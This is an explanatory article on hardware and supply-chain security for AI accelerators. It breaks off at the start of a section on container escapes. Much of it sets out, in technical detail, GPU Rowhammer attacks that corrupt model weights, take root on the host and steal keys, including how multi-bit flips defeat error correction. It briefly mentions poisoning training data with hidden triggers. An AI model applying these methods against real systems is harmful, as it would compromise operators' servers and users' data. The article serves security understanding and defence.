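# Security of AI processors and the hardware supply chain behind them

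## What AI processors are and how they widen the attack surface

An AI accelerator is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company NVIDIA is its leading maker. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and many phones and laptops contain a smaller one, the neural processing unit (NPU). Large AI models run on these chips, which hold both the model and the text people send to it. The chips also add their own memory, drivers, firmware and suppliers, and an attacker can target any of these.

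A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, are stored in large tables, and the processor multiplies each input by them. Thousands of these calculations can run at once because few depend on one another. GPUs suit this work better than the central processing unit (CPU) in an ordinary computer. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences in parallel, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. A CPU uses more of its transistors for caches and for controlling the order of operations, while a GPU uses more for arithmetic. A TPU is even more specialized, and is essentially a matrix multiplier attached to a stack of fast memory.

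None of these chips can run a chatbot alone. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* chapter explains that an application always starts on the CPU, which copies data into the accelerator's memory, starts a program there and can wait for the result. Engineers call the CPU side the host and the accelerator side the device. An AI server is therefore something like two linked computers with separate memories. Its attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to read, change or stop the system, includes both sides and the link.

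Reading, changing and stopping each threaten one of the three properties that security engineers try to protect. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applies these properties to AI. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a patient's medical data or copy a developer's weights. Integrity means that inputs and weights are authentic, so the model gives the same answer it would give without tampering. Availability means that the service responds when needed, which matters most where a delay does harm, as in a self-driving car.

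### One chatbot request, step by step

The operator has to load the model before it can answer any questions. The weights are stored in files on a disk or a network store, and a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes. Anyone who can copy the files has the model, and anyone who can write to them can change its behaviour for every user. Deleting the files stops the service at its next restart.

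The question reaches the host CPU first. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a program for serving language models, then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number), gives the request an identifier and puts it in a queue. This all happens in ordinary host memory, so an attacker with full control of the operating system can read, replace or drop the question. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker may not need to attack the accelerator.

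The serving program reaches the GPU through the driver, the privileged software in the host's operating system that controls the accelerator. The driver reserves memory on the device, sets up addresses and delivers commands. Because much of it runs inside the core of the operating system, a flaw there can let an ordinary program take control of the whole machine, which is called privilege escalation. A driver crash can also make the accelerator unavailable to every program that was using it.

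The tokens then travel to the accelerator, as the weights did earlier, over PCIe (the standard connection for expansion cards) or a faster link such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Much of this transfer uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets the device read and write host memory without going through the CPU. A device with unrestricted DMA could read or overwrite anything in that memory, so the host has a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that limits which parts each device can reach.

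*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes one way a device can get physical memory addresses from the host. The device sends an address to the IOMMU, which looks it up in the host's tables and returns the physical location. The device keeps the result and then accesses memory directly. This saves time, but the host depends on the device to use only the locations it received, and a device running hostile firmware might not. Attackers can also target the PCIe link between device and host. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, cites the Hermes attack of 2021, in which researchers with physical access to the machine extracted entire models from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

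Weights and tokens now sit in the accelerator's own memory. Gaming cards and many workstation GPUs use GDDR, separate memory chips on the circuit board around the processor. Most large data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Tapping a wire on a circuit board is much easier than tapping one inside a sealed package, so some security designs treat HBM as no less trustworthy than the processor. However, sealing the package does not prevent Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

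Encryption does not help much here either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) notes that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to process them. The same memory holds the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the earlier tokens of each conversation, so an intruder could find the model as well as traces of what users wrote.

The accelerator has to pass essentially all the weights through its arithmetic units to produce each token. A worked example in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* splits the 200-billion-weight model across 32 TPUs, and each chip reads its 12.5-gigabyte share from HBM in about 10 milliseconds. Reading that share over a PCIe link at 16 gigabytes a second would take nearly 0.8 seconds per token. The weights therefore stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs.

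An AI processor's power use, timing and radio emissions vary with the computation it is running. An observer can use these side channels to infer something about the model or its input. An attacker can also disturb the power supply or the clock to cause calculation errors, which can change the model's output.

The chip usually processes several people's requests at once. vLLM joins the requests of many users into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to keep each user's text separate. It also stores and reuses the results for openings shared by several prompts, unless the operator adds a "salt" that restricts reuse to requests with the same salt. Because software maintains the separation between users, a bug could let one user's text affect another's answer even if the hardware works correctly.

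Each pass of the model produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the request and repeats the cycle until it reaches a stopping condition. The host then turns the tokens back into text and sends the text to the user. Someone who controls the host can read, rewrite or withhold the answer at this point, regardless of the accelerator's protections.

### Firmware, management controllers and shared GPUs

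Firmware is low-level software stored on a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. A modern GPU contains several small processors with their own firmware, which Gu and colleagues mapped on NVIDIA's H100. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, starts early and receives further firmware from the driver. It checks NVIDIA's digital signature on that firmware before starting the processor that manages the GPU's resources. An attacker who got past the signature check could run code that the operating system cannot reliably inspect.

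The server's main board has another computer on it, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators restart, configure and update the machine remotely, even when the operating system is off. The BMC also provides access to the GPU's settings without going through the operating system. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium found weaknesses, which it named Cloudborne, that could let an attacker plant code in a rented server's BMC. The code stayed there when the server passed to the next customer, and reinstalling the operating system did not remove it.

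Cloud companies also divide single GPUs among tenants, customers whose programs share a machine, because the hardware is expensive. The simplest method is time-slicing, in which programs take turns. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that this method does not isolate memory or faults. A stronger method, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), splits the chip into hardware partitions. Each tenant may then work inside a container, which separates its programs from those of other tenants but uses the same operating system and therefore the same GPU driver.

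How well MIG separates tenants is disputed. Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Its hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of host memory so the driver can move busy regions into GPU memory. The researchers found that all MIG partitions share one limited pool of counters. Heavy use by one tenant pushes out another tenant's counts, and the second tenant can notice because its data is no longer moved into GPU memory when it should be. Two cooperating programs in separate partitions used this effect to send each other about 8,500 bits per second. A spying program could also use delays in the shared driver to tell different language models apart with roughly 90 percent accuracy or better, and to estimate the number of tokens a model was processing to within 4.6 on average.

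NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack does not need a shared NVLink, which seems right because the leak arises in the counters and the driver. But NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse-grained is fair, since it reveals prompt lengths and model types rather than the prompts and weights themselves.

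### The supply chain, from chip design to training data

Everything so far assumes that the parts arrived as their designers intended, which depends on a long chain of companies. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists chips, cloud infrastructure, open-source libraries, datasets and pre-trained models among the things an AI product relies on, and the chips have their own supply chain.

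A chip's design usually includes ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Lee and colleagues identify outside circuit blocks and outsourced manufacture as growing sources of risk, because someone at either stage could insert a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. A packaging plant then joins the processor to its HBM stacks and seals them together. Server makers mount the packages on boards alongside BMCs, network cards and storage, many of which run firmware from different suppliers.

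The next stage is distribution, where the danger is often that someone swaps components. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* warns that a complex supply chain gives counterfeits an opportunity to enter. The group writes standards for attestation, in which hardware issues a signed statement about what it is and what software it is running, so it has an interest in the remedy. Once the servers are installed, the cloud operator decides how to partition them, when to update their firmware and how thoroughly to clean them between customers.

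The remaining stages are software, model and data, and Smith and Ingram give examples of how each can go wrong. In late 2022 attackers gave a malicious package the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework for building models, and uploaded it to the main public index of Python software. The installation tool preferred that index, so some developers received the attackers' version, which collected files and user details from their machines. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, in a file format that can run code when opened. At the data stage an attacker can plant mislabelled examples, or examples with a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave only when the trigger appears.

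Attacks later in this chain are generally easier to carry out and easier to undo. An attacker needs little more than an account to upload a malicious package, and victims can delete it. Altering a circuit requires access to a design team or a factory, but an update cannot rewire the chip once it has been delivered.

### Three classes of hardware attack

Lee and colleagues sort attacks on accelerators by how much of the hardware the defender can still trust. In the first class, the chip can be trusted and the attacker targets the parts outside it, mainly the memory and the wires that lead to it. Such an attacker might cool a memory chip and read its contents after the power goes off, monitor traffic on the wires, or flip stored bits. The second class covers attacks on the chip itself, such as reading side channels, disturbing the power or clock, and opening the package to probe the circuit.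 Many of these require physical access, but some work remotely, for example through software that reports a chip's power use. In the third class, someone has inserted a trojan into the chip during design or manufacture. A trojan typically stays inactive until a rare trigger occurs, so it can pass ordinary factory tests.

Rowhammer on GPU memory is an attack on off-chip parts. So is tapping a server's memory wires to defeat a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. Reading a model from a chip's power use or radio emissions is an attack on the chip. Data that one program leaves in GPU memory, where the next program can read it, is harder to classify because the fault may lie in software that didn't clear it.

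Several other attacks fall outside the scheme. Lee and colleagues deliberately exclude flaws in the host's software. This rules out escapes from a container on a shared GPU server, as well as driver flaws that let an attacker use a phone's AI chip to get around the operating system and attack the rest of the phone. Tampering with a server's firmware does not fit either, although it can reach the model. Geller (2026) reported in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one hardware component could let attackers change weights. Counterfeit chips fit only partly, because a reseller can relabel a genuine but inferior part without touching its design or manufacture.

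Accelerators also have features that make an attacker's work harder. Many arithmetic units run at once, so an outside observer sees only their combined power use. A model has billions of weights to recover, whereas a cryptographic key may be only 128 or 256 bits long. Neural networks also tolerate small random errors, so a saboteur usually has to choose the right bits to change. For these reasons, many of the attacks that Lee and colleagues survey target a model's general structure rather than its individual weights.

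### Why accelerators add risk beyond ordinary servers

Accelerators are valuable targets because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, and the resulting weights sit in plaintext in the memory of a few chips. A chip that only runs a trained model does not normally update those weights, so an altered weight can affect every later answer until the operator notices or reloads the model. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, concludes that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chips it runs on. That is true, though an intruder who already controls the host has easier options than attacking the chips.

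Secrecy about how these chips work may slow attackers, but it also slows independent researchers who would report flaws. Gu and colleagues examined the security features of NVIDIA's H100 and found that the company had published only high-level overviews and kept most of the relevant firmware closed. They had to piece the design together from patents and from messages they intercepted between software and hardware. They still could not determine exactly how two of the chip's security processors divide their duties, because the description in a talk by NVIDIA engineers differed from the one in the company's patents.

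A handful of companies design most data-centre accelerators, and only a few foundries can make the most advanced ones. A flaw in one widely used GPU or its driver can therefore expose many AI companies at once, and a buyer who loses confidence in a supplier has few alternatives.

Operators also have reasons to switch protections off. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* page warns that the IOMMU can redirect traffic between devices through the CPU, "causing a significant performance reduction or even a hang". AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* tells administrators to disable a related PCIe control, Access Control Services, but allows it on virtualised machines. This advice is reasonable for a cluster that serves one trusted customer, but becomes dangerous if the operator later rents the same machines to strangers without changing the setting. Smith and Ingram see similar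 priorities in AI software, where unsafe model files remain in use partly because developers care more about a model's performance than its security.

Finally, the protections on accelerators are newer than those on CPUs. AMD described its technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines in 2016. NVIDIA released the first commercial counterpart for GPUs several years later, with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU version needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and an attacker who breaks into that virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection too. When Gu and colleagues tested it on a server with eight H100s, the protected mode worked with only one GPU at a time, which ruled out any model too large for a single GPU.

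## Flipping bits in GPU memory

With Rowhammer, a program on a GPU can sometimes change another program's data just by reading its own memory fast enough. Researchers have known about the effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, meaning one with its own memory chips. That attack could ruin a model's answers but do little else. Four more attacks followed in 2026, and the latest took control of the host computer even with the GPU's error correction switched on. The attacker needs only permission to run code on the GPU, not physical access or special privileges.

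### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory, like a computer's main memory, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly by reading its value and writing it back at full strength. Lin and colleagues found that a full round of refreshes takes about 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

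The cells lie in rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read a single value, the chip has to open the whole row, which means copying its charges into a buffer. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, and their cells leak a little faster. Normally this does no harm because the next refresh restores the cells. But a program that opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes can disturb a weak cell nearby until it reads as the opposite value. On the A6000 this took at least 12,300 openings. Earlier researchers needed about 139,000 on DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and about 10,000 on its successor, DDR4. Newer chips are easier to disturb because their cells are smaller and closer together.

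A weak cell usually flips in the same direction each time a program hammers it. The attacker can therefore take their time searching their own memory for weak cells, then try to get valuable data stored there.

Memory makers added a defence called target row refresh. The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs open often and gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. In the A6000, the list seems to hold 16 rows per bank. A program that opens more than 16 rows in a bank, most of them decoys, can keep the row next to its target from triggering the extra refresh. Attackers had already beaten the same defence in DDR4 this way.

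### Why GPUs looked hard to attack

An attacker has to know which addresses lie in the same bank and close to one another. NVIDIA does not publish this layout, and its GPUs hide physical addresses even from privileged software. Reading GPU memory is also slow, taking about 300 nanoseconds compared with about 60 on a CPU, so a single thread can open rows only about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. If the attacker divides those openings among 20 rows to include enough decoys, each row gets about 5,000, far below the threshold. GDDR6 also refreshes more often than most CPU memory, which gives the attacker less time, and nobody outside the industry knew what defences it contained.

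Lin and colleagues solved the speed problem by running many GPU threads at once, so new reads could start before earlier ones finished. This brought the total to about 620,000 row openings in 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's limit of about 700,000. They worked out the memory's layout by timing pairs of reads. A pair takes slightly longer when the reads are to different rows of the same bank, because the chip has to close one row before it opens the other.

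Hammering four banks of an A6000 for about 30 hours each produced only eight bit flips in total, with at least one in every bank.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips were enough to wreck a neural network, because some bits of a weight matter far more than others. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the weight equals

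±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024),

where E is the number in the exponent bits and F the number in the fraction bits. A weight of 0.5 has F = 0 and E = 14, because 2^(14 − 15) is one half. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the top bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

This flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 65,536. It works on almost any weight, since every value between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the result is even worse, because the exponent becomes all ones, which stands for infinity or "not a number". The flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, while a flip in the lowest fraction bit turns it into about 0.5005. A weight of 32,768 swamps the small values the network adds to it, and the later layers then work with a meaningless number.

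The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models that took turns on the GPU with the attacker's program. The software that managed GPU memory reassigned freed space immediately, so the attacker could release a piece of memory that contained a weak cell and let the victim's weights be stored there. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent. All five models ended at about 0.1 percent or less, roughly what random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would achieve.

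Those figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight on the weak cell. On average, though, the attacker needed only eight attempts to destroy more than 99 percent of the original accuracy. The choice of cell mattered more, since flips in two of the four cells tested changed fraction bits and lowered average accuracy only from 71.26 to 71.24 percent. None of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format avoided the severe damage.

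This attack sabotages the model rather than stealing it, and it is fairly crude, since an operator would soon notice a model whose answers are no better than chance. But it requires much less access than changing weights through a server's firmware.

### NVIDIA's first answer: error correction

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it and in July published a notice recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair or detect small numbers of flipped bits. This was sound advice at the time because all eight flips were isolated, which ECC repairs.

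On GPUs with GDDR memory, ECC stores its extra bits in ordinary memory, which takes up about 6 percent of the capacity on the A6000. Lin and colleagues also found that ECC cut memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer’s Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy On GDDR6 Memory* noted that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have ECC on by default. Operators of A6000-class cards often leave it off. The Toronto group later found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC disabled by default.

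### From one bit to all of the GPU's memory

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which are a more useful target for an attacker than a random model weight.

Each program on a GPU uses its own set of virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up the matching physical locations in page tables. Each table entry gives the physical location of one block, or page, of the program's memory. The tables also keep programs apart, because a program cannot reach a location that none of its entries points to. The driver writes the entries, and ordinary programs have no access to them. But the page tables are stored in the same GDDR6 memory as everything else, with the same weak cells.

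The researchers arranged for one of the attacker's own page table entries to lie on a weak cell. The flip changed the location in that entry, so the attacker's address now led to memory between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes away, depending on the bit. They then got the driver to place another of the attacker's page tables at the new location. The attacker's program could now read and write that page table as ordinary data, so it could put any location into an entry and then read or change whatever was there.

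The difficult part was getting page tables onto weak cells. The driver normally keeps them in their own block, far from users' data, but when that block fills up, it starts a new one among the users' data. Filling the block in the obvious way would take about 256 gigabytes of memory, and the A6000 has only 48. The researchers found a way to do it with about one gigabyte, and they could tell from a brief delay in memory access when the driver had started a new block. They found 34 flips in six banks, nine of them in usable positions, or about one usable flip for every three hours of searching. After the search, the attack took 17 seconds on average.

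With access to all of the GPU's memory, the researchers stole cryptographic keys from another program that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A secret key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but copying the entire memory took more than ten seconds. The researchers therefore narrowed the search to about 100 likely pages and read those when that program became active. They recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. If the chances are independent, an attacker who watches 100 exchanges will get at least one key about 99 percent of the time.

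Model weights are an easier target because they stay in memory longer. The same team also read them from a running language-model server.

The researchers also altered code in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which programs that use neural networks on the company's GPUs often rely on. They searched 5,436 branch instructions, which control what part of the code runs next, and found one whose removal ruined every model they tested. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while running time changed by less than 7 percent. The paper calls the attack stealthy because a check of the weights would find nothing wrong and users cannot normally inspect the code in GPU memory. The loss of accuracy, however, would be easy to notice.

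### From the GPU to the host

Each page-table entry also has a field that shows whether a location is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who controls a page table can change this field and use the GPU's direct memory access to reach host memory. Which parts they can reach depends on the IOMMU, which restricts such access.

Two other teams published attacks of this kind in 2026, and both needed the IOMMU to be off. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of a weak cell, which lowered the threshold from about 13,000 openings to 8,500. They also attacked several banks at once. Their method produced about 95 flips per bank, compared with fewer than three for GPUHammer on the same card. Once it had found usable flips, their program took 63 seconds on average to gain read and write access to all of the host's memory.

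In GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, at rates from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. This answered the objection that the Toronto group behind GPUHammer might have tested one bad card.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues showed that the problem also affects the RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, on which they found more than 1,100 flips. They corrupted the page directory, the level above the page tables, so that it pointed to a complete page table they had created. This gave them root (administrator) rights on the host.

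According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default. Tom's Hardware therefore listed enabling the IOMMU as an alternative to ECC. The attackers gained control of the host's memory, whoever made its CPU, although the opening line of the Schneier on Security post describes the result as control of "NVIDIA CPUs".

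Enabling the IOMMU would have stopped GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, but not GPUBreach. Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU has to be able to write messages for the driver to a few buffers in host memory. Normally only the GPU's own management hardware writes there, and the driver used many of the values without checking them. GPUBreach overwrote one such value, causing the driver to copy more data than its buffer could hold. The excess overwrote other data that the driver relied on, and this let the attacking program gain root privileges.

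The IOMMU worked as intended here, and the weakness was in the driver. Gururaj Saileshwar, who leads the Toronto work, attributed the last step to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" in a statement carried by The Hacker News (2026). Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used unchecked values from the GPU. They also assumed the attacker could learn certain addresses inside the operating system through a separate side channel, which other researchers have shown to be possible.

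These driver flaws do not depend on the model of GPU. The host attack worked on both a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, though the team had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced real ones. Anyone who finds a way to flip bits on another NVIDIA GPU could therefore reuse much of the attack. Unlike the container escapes that threaten shared GPU servers, the attack does not require a flaw in container software.

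The group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. The company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The group also informed Google, which paid them a $600 bounty.

### GPUThor and the jump in the number of flips

All of these attacks assumed that ECC was off. Even on the most vulnerable card, they produced only about 4,000 flips per gigabyte, sparse enough for ECC to repair. That changed with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CCS security conference in November 2026.

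Earlier attacks opened each decoy row about as often as the rows next to the weak cell, so most of the openings went to decoys. Attackers on CPUs had long concentrated on the rows next to the weak cell, but this did not work on GPUs because a GPU saves time by merging some repeated requests for the same row, which prevents the extra openings. The Toronto group found how to prevent the merging. They also discovered that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. As a result, they could open the rows next to the weak cell 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

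Researchers tested four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere GPUs. The A4000 and A4500 produced about 73,000 and 75,000 flips per gigabyte, the A6000 about 114,000 and the A5000 about 378,000. The best known attack on DDR4 reaches 550,000. The table uses the GPUThor paper's figures for the A6000, the only card on which researchers tried all five attacks.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Most serious result | IOMMU | ECC |
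|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Not relevant | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Full access to host memory | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | On or off, depending on the error used | On |

Few bit flips are useful to an attacker, so producing more of them makes an attack faster. Hu and colleagues could use only about 9 percent of their flips. With ECC off, the Toronto group's combination of the new hammering method and the GPUBreach attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on each of the four GPUs, including the search for a usable flip. With GPUHammer's method, the same attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

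More flips also fall close together. In 16-byte blocks, the size that matters for ECC on these cards, the researchers counted 387 cases of two flips and two cases of three flips. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

### How two or three flips defeat error correction

These GPUs use a code that can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. A small version of the code numbers the bits of a block from 1 to 7 in binary. When the hardware reads the block, it uses stored check bits to calculate a result that combines the numbers of all the flipped bits digit by digit, giving 0 where digits match and 1 where they differ. An extra check bit shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

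If only bit 5 flips, the result is 101, which is binary for 5, and the number of flips is odd. The hardware then flips bit 5 back, which corrects the data.

If bits 3 and 5 both flip, their positions, 011 and 101, combine to give 110, and the number of flips is even. The hardware detects an error but cannot repair the block, because flips in bits 2 and 4, or in bits 1 and 7, would have given the same result. It reports an uncorrectable error.

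If bits 3, 5 and 7 flip, the result is 001 and the number of flips is odd, just as if only bit 1 had flipped. The hardware therefore changes bit 1, which was correct, and records a successful repair, leaving four wrong bits in the block without any warning.

NVIDIA does not disclose its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. The code must differ somewhat from the textbook version, because eight check bits are one too few to detect every double error in 128 bits of data, but they saw the same behaviour. A triple flip on the A6000 led the hardware to change a fourth bit, and the GPU logged the event as a corrected error.

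Three flips therefore let the attacker corrupt a page-table entry without triggering an error report. The program keeps running, and the rest of the GPUBreach attack works as before, even with the IOMMU enabled.

The hardware detects two flips, but the GPU does not stop at once. The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the programs on the card, and until then they can keep using the corrupted data. That is too short for GPUBreach's attack on the driver, but if the IOMMU is off, a malicious program can write directly to host memory and make itself root in less than a millisecond. It keeps root access after the GPU has crashed.

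The researchers demonstrated both methods only on their own A6000. The other three GPUs belonged to a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, so the one-minute takeovers on those cards did not test ECC. On the A6000, four banks produced 94 double errors, 26 of them usable, and one triple error, also usable. Finding a suitable set of flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

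There is therefore a fair amount of evidence for the double-error method, but the triple-error method depends on one lucky find. The A5000 produced triple flips with ECC off and would probably be easier to attack, but nobody has shown this. Turning on both ECC and the IOMMU still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker then needs a triple error to take over the host.

Causing a crash is simpler. Any double error stops every program on these cards, and the GPU then needs a reset. Under attack, the A6000 had about one such error per hour. At the recovery times other researchers have measured in data centres, this would keep a server down for about five and a half hours a day. The paper also describes a possible warranty fraud. The GPU replaces a faulty row with a spare after each double error, but it has only eight spares per bank, and the ninth error marks the card as defective.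 The researchers reached that point in 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could wear out a card and claim a new one.

NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026. Until then, NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on ECC. NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep the findings confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new security notice. The code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is already public. The GPUThor paper says its code "will be available" but gives no date, so the paper's appearance at the November conference does not show that the code was released that month.

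### Which GPUs are affected

The confirmed cases are all Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory: the A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060. But not every Ampere card is vulnerable to the known methods. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A10 or a laptop RTX 3080. They also found none on newer Ada cards, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory or on an A30 with HBM2.

Eight Ada workstation cards likewise withstood testing by Hu and colleagues. They describe the cards' memory as GDDR6X, while the GPUThor paper classifies it as a newer kind of GDDR6. Either way, it may have better defences. Tom's Hardware reported that cards with GDDR7 had also withstood testing so far.

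The A100 matters more because it is a data-centre GPU. GPUHammer tested four banks of one in 2025 and found no bit flips, but it used the weak early method that produced only eight flips on the A6000. GPUThor did not test the A100. The card's HBM2e memory also has error correction inside the memory chips, which would hide isolated flips. Other researchers have used special test equipment to produce Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, at a threshold of around 20,000 row openings, so stacked memory is not immune in principle.

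Wccftech also reported no flips on the H100 and RTX 5090, but GPUHammer did not test either card. The paper mentions them only as examples of GPUs with error correction inside the memory.

The largest AI models mostly run on GPUs with HBM, and nobody has demonstrated any of these attacks on those GPUs. The immediate risk is to workstations and to smaller cloud services that rent out GDDR6 cards. Researchers have run every test so far on their own machines or on rented ones they controlled, and none of the papers reports an attack by criminals.

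It is also unclear how well MIG, NVIDIA's stronger form of GPU sharing, would protect against bit-flip attacks. MIG divides the memory so that tenants do not share a bank. The GPUHammer paper concluded that this would stop one tenant from corrupting another's data. The GPUBreach paper, which deals with an attacker who corrupts their own page tables, lists the effect of MIG as unknown.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

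Memory can also fail without an attack, because cells wear out and stray radiation occasionally flips a bit. With ECC on, an operator can see how many errors the GPU has corrected and how many faulty rows it has replaced. Lin and colleagues suggest watching both counts for sudden jumps. With ECC off, the operator doesn't have these counts, and the first sign of a fault may be a model that produces nonsense.

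A jump in memory errors does not prove an attack, because a failing chip can cause one too, but the pattern of errors should help identify the cause. A worn-out cell keeps failing regardless of who is using the card, and radiation causes errors at random. Rowhammer errors should cluster in particular banks, appear while one customer's program is running and stop when it stops. If the operator moves that program to another vulnerable card and the errors follow it, a failing chip is probably not the cause.

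A careful attacker can stay partly hidden. The GPU replaces a row only after an uncorrectable error, so a triple flip doesn't trigger a replacement. The four-day search on the A6000 also avoided double errors by raising the intensity slowly and locating the weak cells one at a time. The search causes many corrected errors, but the counter for them becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stops. An operator who looks only at the latest change in the count might therefore think the card is healthy.

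Some remedies need only new software. The driver could keep page tables permanently away from users' data, or put them in unpredictable places. It could also check every value it receives from the GPU, which would stop GPUBreach from bypassing the IOMMU but would not protect data on the GPU itself. A lasting solution requires changes to the memory itself. Newer memory standards include ways to count how often programs open each row and to refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. Stronger error-correcting codes could correct several flips at once, but they would take up even more memory and bandwidth than the existing ECC, which many operators of these cards already leave off.

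## Escaping the container on a shared GPU server

Flaws in ordinary software have offered a much quicker way to take over a GPU server than Rowhammer, which may require attackers to search the GPU's memory for days. Cloud customers usually deliver their programs in containers. In 2024 and 2025 NVIDIA fixed three flaws in the software that connects containers to its GPUs, each of which let a hostile container take over the whole machine. There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of them.

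### How a container gets access to a GPU

A container holds a program together with the libraries, settings and other files it needs. Its author saves these as an image, a template from which any server can start an identical copy. Containers share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. The kernel makes each container look like a separate computer to the program inside by limiting which files, devices and other programs it can see, and it also limits how much memory and processor time the container can use. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the layer beneath it.

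The cloud security company Wiz found that AI services such as Hugging Face and Replicate tend to run models in containers on GPUs that several customers share.

By default, a container cannot access the GPU. It also needs libraries that match the host's GPU driver, and whoever builds an image cannot know the driver version in advance. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit supplies both the device and the libraries. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the container software runs a small program called a hook after creating a container but before starting it. The hook reads the container's configuration and attaches the right GPUs.

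The hook runs on the host as root because attaching the host's devices and files requires administrator rights. But it also handles files that a customer supplied, and Wiz pointed out that it does so before the container's main security restrictions take effect. A mistake in the hook can therefore expose the host directly.

### CVE-2024-0132 and its incomplete fix

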